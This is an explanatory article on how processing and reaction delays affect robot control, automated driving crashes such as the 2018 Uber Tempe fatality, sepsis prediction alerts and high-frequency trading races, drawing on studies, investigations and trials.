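All these calculations need equations for both the machine and its controller. For large neural networks, researchers mostly measure the effect of delay instead. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers simulated a robot arm handling moving objects and controlled the inference time. Their main model, π0.5, plans ten movements at a time. The arm carries out five of them in a quarter of a second, then stands still until the next plan is ready.

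When objects moved at 10 cm/s, an inference time of 100 ms cut the success rate for putting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. The success rate for picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. Putting the bowl down is harder because its centre has to be within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and at 10 cm/s the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. When the objects hardly moved, even an inference time of 200 ms changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

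Delay also hurt performance by making the arm stop and wait. In a task where the arm had to drop a package into a moving basket, a 200 ms delay slowed its approach by 34%, and it fell behind the basket and succeeded in 48.5% of attempts. When it continued the rest of its old plan while the model computed, it succeeded in 81.5%. The information was equally old in both cases, so the pauses explain much of the loss. Continuing an old plan is not always a good fallback, because the same change raised the success rate of another model, GR00T N1.7, only from 30% to 32%, and sometimes made that model worse in the plate task.

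*FutureRTC* (2026) studies the harm that delay still causes when a robot keeps moving. In one test, the researchers gave the model the camera image and robot position from the moment its movements would start, which a real robot could not know in advance. The success rate then stayed the same at every delay, which suggests that stale information was causing the harm. Their method therefore predicts that image and position, adding less than 4 ms to π0.5's inference time.

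Even a command that arrives before the next one is due can be too late for good control. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned robot controller that issues a command every 100 ms. The robot moved smoothly with an end-to-end latency of about 40 ms, including 5 ms for inference. When the researchers raised the inference time to 60 ms, the robot's movements became jerky and its performance dropped substantially, even though the total latency would have been about 95 ms, less than the 100 ms between commands.

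## How does delay cause crashes in automated driving?

An automated car can react late because its software takes too long to recognise a danger it already has evidence of, or because the brakes or steering respond too long after the software recognises the danger. Both delays contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and slow computing seems to have had little to do with either.

### The Tempe crash

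On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

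| Time before impact | Speed | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
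| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | bicycle | in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | bicycle | in the car's path; the software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
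| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | | the operator turns the steering wheel |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 107 m away. Software normally predicts where something is going by comparing its current position with earlier ones. Uber's software stored the earlier positions but ignored them whenever it changed an object's classification. It then usually treated the woman as a new object that was standing still. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

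The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, crossing the road away from a crosswalk was not among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. It could have predicted such a crossing only from her movement, after tracking her as a pedestrian for long enough.

As a result, the software placed her in the car's path 4.4 s after the first detection. A faster computer would probably not have helped much, because the software sometimes updated its classification within 0.1 s and reported no sensor or system failures. For most of those 4.4 s, it promptly produced wrong answers. These wrong answers, which Avižienis and colleagues would call content failures, delayed the right one until 1.2 s before impact.

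### Could the car have stopped?

At 1.2 s before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h, or 19.3 m/s). The recorded speeds imply that it was then about 22 m from the point of impact. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², so the car would have needed this distance to stop:

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m

Immediate braking therefore could not have stopped the car before it reached her, but it would have slowed it to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), which is about 8 m/s or 29 km/h. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

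This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, which means that full braking took 1.4 s to develop. The table shows how the outcome changes if braking starts 1.2 s before impact and the woman is still in the car's path:

| Braking | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² at once | impact at about 29 km/h |
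| up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit at the time) | impact at about 56 km/h |
| up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's limit after the crash) | impact at about 38 km/h |
| 9 m/s² at once (what the car could achieve on that road, according to police tests) | the car stops about 1 m short |

Even in the last case, a delay of 0.1 s before the brakes took hold would have used up the remaining metre.

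By the same figures, to stop in time the car had to start braking about 1.5 s before impact if 7 m/s² was available at once, or about 2.2 s before if braking built up at 5 m/s³. The software recognised the danger 1.2 s before impact, which was a second too late under its own braking limits, so a full stop was already impossible when it began to suppress braking.

Acting late then removed most of the remaining chance to reduce the impact. When the suppression ended, the car was less than 4 m from the woman, and full braking from there would have slowed it by only about 5 km/h.

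A car can avoid a pedestrian without stopping, because braking gives the person more time to walk clear. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 s, in which a person walks roughly 0.6 m. Volvo simulated what the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system would have started to brake 1.4 s before impact and avoided her in 17 variations, because she would have moved out of the way. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Uber had switched the system off during automated driving, partly because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's.

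### Why the software waited

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder, or increasing braking force faster, than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

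In *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Mogg (2026) reports that hard braking has injured test drivers. A sudden stop can also cause a crash with the vehicle behind.

Whether an automated car should wait before braking depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as one needless emergency stop. Braking at once is then better than ignoring the alarm if the chance that it is real is more than about 1 in 1,000. Waiting for more evidence may be better still, but only if the delay adds little risk. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 19 m during each second of delay.

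Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. She was looking down at her phone until about 1 s before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

Even without the wait, the software would not have braked fully at 1.2 s. It applied maximum braking only if this could avoid the collision completely, and by then it could not do so within its limits. In such cases, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

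After the crash, Uber removed both the wait and this rule. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 s before impact and started braking more than 4 s before impact, early enough for the car to stop without emergency braking.

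### When the danger appears suddenly

In other crashes, the automated system has hardly any evidence of the hazard until the last moment. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a January 2026 crash near a school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old got out of a car and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo robotaxi travelling at 27 km/h braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

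Waymo said that its car had slowed to less than 10 km/h before it hit the child, and that according to its own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026). If both brake at 7 m/s², slowing from 27 to 10 km/h takes about 3.6 m, and slowing from 27 to 23 km/h takes about 1.3 m. The human driver would then have started braking about 2.3 m later, which is about 0.3 s at 27 km/h. At the same braking rate, braking less than 0.1 s earlier would have been enough to stop the Waymo car before it reached the child.

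A lower speed could have had the same effect as a faster reaction. The car was about 12 m past the end of a 24 km/h zone. At 24 km/h, it would have stopped in about 3.2 m, less than the 3.6 m over which it braked. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the US road safety regulator is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school.

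### Adding delay in a simulator

Each crash shows the effect of delay in only one situation, but in a simulator researchers can repeat the same drives with different delays. Weng and Yun (2026) did this in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, using a small neural network that turns images from a single camera directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. They tested each setting on 12 runs in CARLA, a common driving simulator, covering two routes in each of two towns at three levels of traffic. After the network computed a command, the car kept following the previous one until the added delay had passed.

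With up to 100 ms of added delay, every version of the network completed at least 11 of its 12 runs and had collisions in at most 25% of them. With 200 ms, no version completed more than one run, and each had collisions in 83 to 100% of its runs. Performance dropped sharply at around 150 ms.

Delay adds distance to every stop. Weng and Yun give the stopping distance as

stopping distance = *v*² / (2*a*) + *vL*

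where *v* is the speed, *a* the maximum braking and *L* the delay. At 30 km/h, another 100 ms adds only 0.8 m, which seems too little to explain why a network that rarely crashed began to crash on almost every run. It seems more likely that the delay made the steering unstable, as happens when a control loop exceeds its delay margin.

For delays of 100 ms or more, Weng and Yun also lengthened the control period to match the delay. At 200 ms, the car received five commands a second instead of 20. The results therefore do not show how much of the harm came from old information and how much from fewer chances to correct the steering.

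The 150 ms limit comes from one small network, and other designs can work with some older information. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a much larger driving model into a slow part and a fast part. The slow part learns to anticipate the next 2 s of traffic, and its results are 1.0 to 1.9 s old when the fast part uses them. The fast part also uses current camera images for every decision, which takes about 110 ms. The system scored 80.3 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tasks.

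Driving style also affects how much delay matters. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) compared two models, UniAD and VAD. VAD was more sensitive to delay because it drove faster and more aggressively, even though its computing time varied less from frame to frame.

### A field test with a real van

Huang and colleagues road-tested DriveVA, which had the highest benchmark score of the models they considered, in an electric van. Its inference time met the 1.2 s limit, but it typically took 1.5 s from camera to finished plan, and never less than 1.40 s.

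The extra time went on work outside the model. The van's software spent about 0.12 s preparing and compressing each image before inference began, and then another 0.34 s or so on other steps, such as decoding images and sending the plan to the controller.

The controller also had to keep using each plan until the next one arrived. DriveVA could start a new plan only from an image taken after it had finished the last one, and the software supplied images every 0.5 s, so new plans arrived every 1.5 s. The image behind each plan was 1.5 s old when the plan arrived and 3 s old when the next plan replaced it, for an average age of 2.25 s. Huang and colleagues measured a median age of 2.26 s. At 4 m/s, a vehicle covers about 9 m in that time.

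Other programs on the van's computer could slow the models further. ReCogDrive, another of the models, typically took 0.63 s for inference when it ran by itself and 1.33 s when the van's usual programs and display tools were also running. Under that load, three of the five models the researchers timed took more than 1.2 s for inference alone.

On a 143 m route with one right turn, DriveVA completed none of its five trips, because the safety driver had to take over each time. The three models that met the limit from camera to plan completed 14 of 15 trips between them. This might suggest that delay caused DriveVA's failures, but other results make that less certain:

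- ReCogDrive also failed all five of its trips, although it had missed the limit by only 4 ms. Huang and colleagues consider this margin too small to explain the result.
- In an earlier test of DriveVA at walking pace, the safety driver took over seven times. A rater who did not know which control method was in use attributed four takeovers to bad plans, two to outside events and only one to a stale command.
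- The model that still completed the route with an extra second of delay, called LTF, was then working from images that were typically 2.34 s old, about as old as DriveVA's.

DriveVA was too slow for its limit, but its plans may also have been worse. LTF provides the clearest evidence that delay itself can cause failure, because the researchers changed only the delay. When they added two seconds of delay, the images were typically 3.88 s old. The steering wheel swung further and further, up to 220°, and the van left its lane on both trips.

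### General-purpose models at the wheel

General-purpose AI models can take much longer to decide. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four of them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course marked by cones in an empty car park. Each model could look through the car's cameras, stop the car, or set its steering and speed for 5 to 60 s. The car carried out each command while the model worked on the next, and braked if the command ran out before the next one arrived. A safety driver braked and ended the attempt if the car left the course or was about to hit something.

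| Model | Median time to a new command | Share of the course completed in each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 49%, 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 8%, 11%, 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 9%, 10%, 45% |

The times run from the model's previous action, such as looking through the cameras, to its next driving command. When one of Astra's commands took effect, the car had typically driven about 4 m since the camera took the model's latest image. On Grok's second attempt, the last command came 17 s after the last image. By then the car had rolled 7.4 m, and it crossed the line of cones.

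An old image can still be useful if little has changed. Fable once acted on an image that was 55 s old, but the car had moved only 2.1 m because it had been standing still for most of that time. The car braked when a command ran out, so it spent much of Fable's delay standing still. That is a fairly harmless fallback in an empty car park.

But the stops made the car harder to steer, because its steering worked only once it was rolling. The wheel typically took 4.0 s to complete 90% of a turn from a standstill and 1.9 s when the car was already moving.

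The researchers also found that delay can make a correct answer unusable. In an early version of the system, the models planned whole paths from the latest image. During one test, the car moved 2.4 m while a model was planning a turn. The turn was valid, but the software rejected it because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path.

Most failures had a main cause other than delay. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on. Sol was almost as fast as Astra but made the least progress, while Fable was the slowest and came second. Each model had only one session, with its attempts in the same conversation, so the ranking could easily change if the test were repeated.

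Astra dealt with its delay by driving more slowly. After the first attempt, it noted that the car travelled several more metres during the several seconds it took to interpret images and send commands. On its second attempt, it commanded speeds of 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, down from 0.7 to 1.5 m/s, and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13. It finished in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, on a course that Ramabadran and colleagues expect a person to complete in well under a minute. In the 4.9 s that Astra typically needed for a new command, a car covers about 4 m at 0.8 m/s and 68 m at 50 km/h.

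## When does a clinical alert come too late to help?

Hospital staff often have hours to act, rather than the fractions of a second available in a car. But the information behind a medical alert also takes longer to arrive, so the alert can still come too late. Researchers have studied this closely for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs such as the lungs and kidneys begin to fail.

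Sepsis patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite an estimate that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If the increase is relative and compounds hourly, a 10% risk of death becomes about 12.7% after a six-hour delay. Treatment therefore has a soft deadline, meaning that its benefit shrinks gradually with delay.

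### Where the hours go

An infection may speed up a patient's pulse and breathing, but the hospital's records won't show this until someone measures them or takes blood. Blood values can also change late. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that creatinine, which doctors use to assess kidney function, can lag behind a loss of that function by hours or days. After a sample is taken, more hours can pass before the result comes back and appears in the patient's record.

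A model then turns the record into a risk score. Perhaps the most widely used sepsis models in the United States come from Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software. They calculate a new score every 15 minutes, so a faster computer would hardly help. Missing data, however, can cause long delays. The current version is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that 10% to 30% of sepsis patients at four health systems had already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of that hour. The model had no usable score in time to warn anyone about them.

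Someone also has to see the alert. In two emergency departments in Houston, Texas, the Epic sepsis model's alert appeared only when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Clinicians may then take hours to respond. At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, they evaluated 53% of the alerts from another system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), within an hour and 73% within three hours. Staff then have to order, prepare and give the antibiotics.

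### Two kinds of lead time

An alert's lead time is how long before a stated reference event it appears. Sepsis studies use two very different reference events.

The first is the recorded event, when a patient's data first meet a formal definition of sepsis. A common definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. The second is recognition, when clinicians realise that the patient may have sepsis. Nobody can observe that moment directly, so researchers often estimate it from the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which helps show how badly the illness is affecting the body).

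In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. They may have been quicker to treat than they would be on a busy ward, since every case they read about was sepsis.

The following timeline shows an invented patient with the same gap of seven hours:

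| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | A nurse measures a fast pulse and fast breathing |
| 07:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood tests and antibiotics |
| 08:00 | The patient gets the first dose |
| 11:15 | Some of the test results appear in the record |
| 11:30 | The model's score crosses its threshold and an alert appears |
| 14:00 | Further results show organ failure, and the record meets the Sepsis-3 definition |

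The alert comes 4.5 hours after the doctor recognised the problem and 3.5 hours after the first dose, but a study that uses the recorded event would count it as an early warning because it comes 2.5 hours before that event. The alert also depends partly on the doctor's own suspicion, because the model used the results of tests she had ordered.

If the doctor had missed the signs at 07:00, the same alert could have brought treatment forward by hours. How far an alert comes ahead of clinicians recognising the problem therefore depends on the staff as well as the model. Treatment has a soft deadline, but the alert has a nearly firm one, because it is worth little once clinicians have recognised the problem and acted. A late alert is a safety failure only if the staff have missed the problem and are relying on the system to catch it.

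### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

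*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 on the records of about 77,000 adults hospitalized at University of Michigan Health. The AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

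One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could affect the score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that such data can make a model more accurate but may enter the record too late to help clinicians act sooner.

Clinicians' actions reveal a lot about their patients. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which some models used only administrative data and records of staff activity. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models came close to the published results of models that used full patient records.

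However, Yang and colleagues note that leaving out later predictions also changes which patients and moments remain in the test. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is therefore only an approximate measure of how much version 1 relied on clinicians' judgement.

In the Houston study, Ostermayer and colleagues directly measured the timing of alerts across 145,885 emergency visits in 2023, of which 5,433 met the definition of sepsis. Version 1 alerted in 2,253 of these, or 41%. About half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. The median lead time was 0 minutes, with an 80% interval from 6 hours 42 minutes after onset to 12 hours before it.

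The Houston study used the rise in the organ-failure score as its reference event. If clinicians there usually suspected sepsis before that rise, as those in the survey did, the typical alert came after they already suspected it. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have influenced some of the treatment the study recorded.

According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals had moved to version 2.

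### Version 2

In 2022, Epic released version 2, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using a threshold at each that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The table shows median lead times for correctly flagged patients and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

| Health system | Lead time before recorded sepsis | Lead time before recognition | Flagged patients with sepsis |
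|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 7.3 h | 7.1 h | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 10.3 h | 3.4 h | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 1.9 h | 1.4 h | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 4.2 h | 3.2 h | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before recorded sepsis and only slightly lower, 0.80 to 0.90, before recognition. But in Oregon, the median lead time was two thirds shorter when measured to recognition instead of recorded sepsis. For at least a quarter of the correctly flagged patients there, the warning came at about the same time as recognition.

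These medians are not directly comparable with the 0 minutes in Houston, because the Houston figure includes alerts that came after sepsis had begun, which count as negative lead times. Wong and colleagues excluded such late predictions, so a patient whose score crossed the threshold too late counts as a missed case and does not lower the median. Their analysis also leaves out the patients without a blood count in the first hour. If those patients are counted as missed cases too, the model flagged only about 42% of all sepsis patients in time at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

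Another problem is that the hospitals were already using version 2 to alert staff. An alert's lead time before recognition is five minutes if a doctor orders antibiotics five minutes later, but seven hours if everyone ignores it for that long. Once a system is in use, a long lead time can therefore mean that nobody acted on the warning.

The definition of sepsis also leaves out some of the patients an alert might help most. To count as a case, a patient had to receive antibiotics and a culture at some point, so the results omit anyone with sepsis that clinicians never recognised or treated.

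Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at nine hospitals in Massachusetts and nearby without showing clinicians its scores, which avoided the influence of alerts. The model scored patients in 198,494 visits. Its median lead time was 1.4, 3.4 or 4.5 hours, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

Under Sepsis-3, version 2's AUROC did not fall when the evaluation included only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the evaluation included only predictions made before the first lactate order. Clinicians may order a lactate test because they already suspect sepsis, so version 2 may still be weaker at the earliest stage.

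### Do alerts save lives?

A long lead time helps only if it results in earlier or better treatment. The best-known evidence comes from TREWS, a sepsis alert system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026). The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a study in which TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 sepsis patients flagged before they started antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did.

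This does not prove that the quick responses saved lives, because response times were not randomized. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss TREWS alerts about sepsis patients who lacked typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways. These patients may be more likely to die no matter how quickly someone responds, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for that.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, and some have found faster treatment. In a trial of 574 sepsis patients at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert cut the median time from first assessment to antibiotics from 50 to 46 minutes. If mortality rises by 4% an hour, those four minutes would hardly matter. But most of the improvement was in the longest waits, which the median doesn't reflect. The share of patients who waited more than three hours fell from 11% to 5.5%.

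An earlier trial of 598 emergency department patients combined a warning in the patient's record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent about 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 days. Because the trial tested the two measures together, it cannot show how much of the gain came from the warning and how much from involving the pharmacist sooner.

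Alerts can also warn clinicians who already suspect sepsis that they may miss a treatment deadline. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a randomised trial of pages sent to staff when a patient was at risk of not getting all the recommended care within three hours. The share of patients who received that care rose from 17.1% to 22.7%. Mortality was almost the same, 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths.

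SCREEN, published in the medical journal JAMA, is by far the largest of these trials. Critical Care Reviews describes it in detail. Five hospitals in Saudi Arabia introduced alerts ward by ward in random order between 2019 and 2021. A simple rule, not an AI model, triggered an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state. On wards where the alerts had not yet been introduced, the system generated them but normally kept them hidden.

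Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the others. After adjustment for the period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. The results can differ this much because more patients had visible alerts later in the trial, during the pandemic. In the visible-alert group, 11.8% had COVID-19 when they arrived, compared with 5.2% of the others. The evidence that the alerts saved lives therefore depends on how well the statistical model corrected for such changes.

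Visible alerts did change care. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when it was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. But visible alerts may also have caused harm. New kidney dialysis rose from 3.6% to 4.5% of patients, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment, also became slightly more common.

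The 15% reduction is close to the 19% in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies of alerts and mortality. Alerts may therefore save lives, but these trials compare alerts with no alerts. None of them randomly assigned patients to earlier or later alerts, so they cannot show how much an extra hour of warning helps.

A study listed on Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, looks at an earlier step. Its main outcome is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after a high risk score. The study began in February 2026, and the researchers expect to finish collecting data for this outcome in December 2027.

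### Alerts that come too early

*Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals tried to solve the problem of late alerts by predicting sepsis sooner. The hospitals' first system detected existing signs of severe sepsis, and clinicians found it largely redundant because they were already monitoring or treating most of the patients it flagged. The developers then built a second system to predict sepsis before it began.

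Clinicians liked the second system less, and it led to fewer changes in care. Patients were often stable when the alert arrived, and clinicians had no agreed response. Without an identifiable infection, doctors had nothing to treat, and giving antibiotics anyway would have exposed some healthy patients to side effects.

An alert is most useful after there is something to act on but before clinicians would have acted without it. This period may last for hours when a patient has unusual symptoms, but it may not exist when the case is obvious.

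The median lead time can hide alerts outside this period. In Oregon, a quarter of the correctly flagged patients crossed the threshold more than 81 hours before recorded sepsis. These alerts count as successes, but a doctor who checked such a patient at once might have found no sign of sepsis. A high score three days ahead may simply mean that the patient is frail or seriously ill. Some evaluations try to allow for this. The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, for example, gave no credit for predictions more than 12 hours early.

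An early score can still be useful if staff respond to it in a suitable way. Wong and colleagues suggest putting such patients on a watchlist. A nurse could then measure their vital signs more often, which would shorten the first step in the chain without committing anyone to treatment.

### How false alerts cause delay

Developers can also make alerts earlier by lowering the score that triggers them, but this produces more false alerts. Dutta and colleagues found that the model flagged 21% of hospital visits at their best-balanced threshold for Sepsis-3. Staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

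The burden is greater when the model has to predict whether a patient will develop sepsis soon. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. If a nurse needed 10 minutes to check each alert, 35 would take almost six hours. If the alerts arrived close together and one nurse had to check them all, a patient near the end of the queue could lose more time waiting than the early alert had saved.

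Frequent alerts can also make people slower to respond. At the Johns Hopkins hospitals, clinicians were less likely to evaluate a TREWS alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

One remedy is to suppress repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. It greatly reduced the number of alerts but could not make them more accurate. It could also delay an alert that is needed. If a doctor rightly dismisses an alert at 08:00 and the patient gets worse at 10:00, the system sends no new alert until 16:00. A safer rule might allow a new alert when the score rises sharply.

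Hospitals can also set the alert threshold to match the number of patients their staff can assess. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) give a simple example with 100 people in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for a service, or 60% if the system flags them. Flagging the 40 people with the highest scores leads to 30 requests on average. If there is room for 40, flagging 60 people would help more of those in need. If there is room for only 10, flagging 30 is better, because places are assigned at random among those who ask, and extra requests from people who need the service less would crowd out some who need it more.

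Chan and colleagues then simulated sepsis alerts using data from eight New York hospitals. With common ways of setting the alert threshold, staff would have reached up to 40% fewer of the patients who needed care than with the best threshold. When each model used its own best threshold, staff could reach up to 22.8% more of these patients with a model whose AUROC was 0.806 than with one whose AUROC was 0.826. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce far more alerts than staff could handle.

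## What harm does a late decision do in trading?

Stock exchanges process orders one at a time, so a trader can lose money by being a few millionths of a second late. Each of these losses is small, and another trader gains what the first one loses. A delay in stopping a faulty trading system is much more dangerous, because it can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars and distort prices for everyone else.

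### Offers that go stale

Some trading firms post standing offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price. Each offer stays open until someone accepts it or the firm cancels it, so investors can trade whenever they like. But the price reflects what the firm knew when it posted the offer. If news then changes the share's value, anyone who accepts the offer before the firm can cancel it profits at the firm's expense, a practice economists call latency arbitrage.

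Suppose a firm offers to sell 400 shares at £10.00 each. The price of a related investment then rises, which makes the shares worth £10.005 each. The firm's computer and a rival's computer detect the change at the same moment, and both react correctly. The rival's order to buy reaches the exchange after 33 µs (millionths of a second), and the firm's cancellation arrives after 40 µs. The exchange has already sold the shares, so it rejects the cancellation as too late. The firm has received £4,000 for shares worth £4,002. If its cancellation had taken 32 µs, it would have avoided this £2 loss.

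The cancellation has a firm deadline, since it is worthless after 33 µs. A competitor sets this deadline, whereas physics sets the deadline in driving. If both computers were twice as fast, the rival's order would arrive after 16.5 µs and the cancellation after 20 µs, and the firm would still lose £2. A firm has to be faster than its rivals to avoid the loss, so firms keep spending money on speed. Some send data between exchanges by microwave because signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre.

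### How often traders lose these races

Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show only who won a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020) obtained the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the failures. The records covered the 350 largest listed UK companies for nine weeks in autumn 2015. They contained about 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

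The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly later, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays in its computers. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races per day, or about one a minute, and these races made up about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, as in the example above.

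The winners' total profits were 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or 42p on a trade of £10,000. They were 0.53 basis points of trading outside the races. Investors paid just over 3 basis points to trade, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. They estimate that about £60 million a year is at stake in the UK and $5 billion worldwide. The worldwide figure is less certain because it assumes that other markets resemble London. The version published in 2022 kept the 17% and $5 billion estimates, according to Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*.

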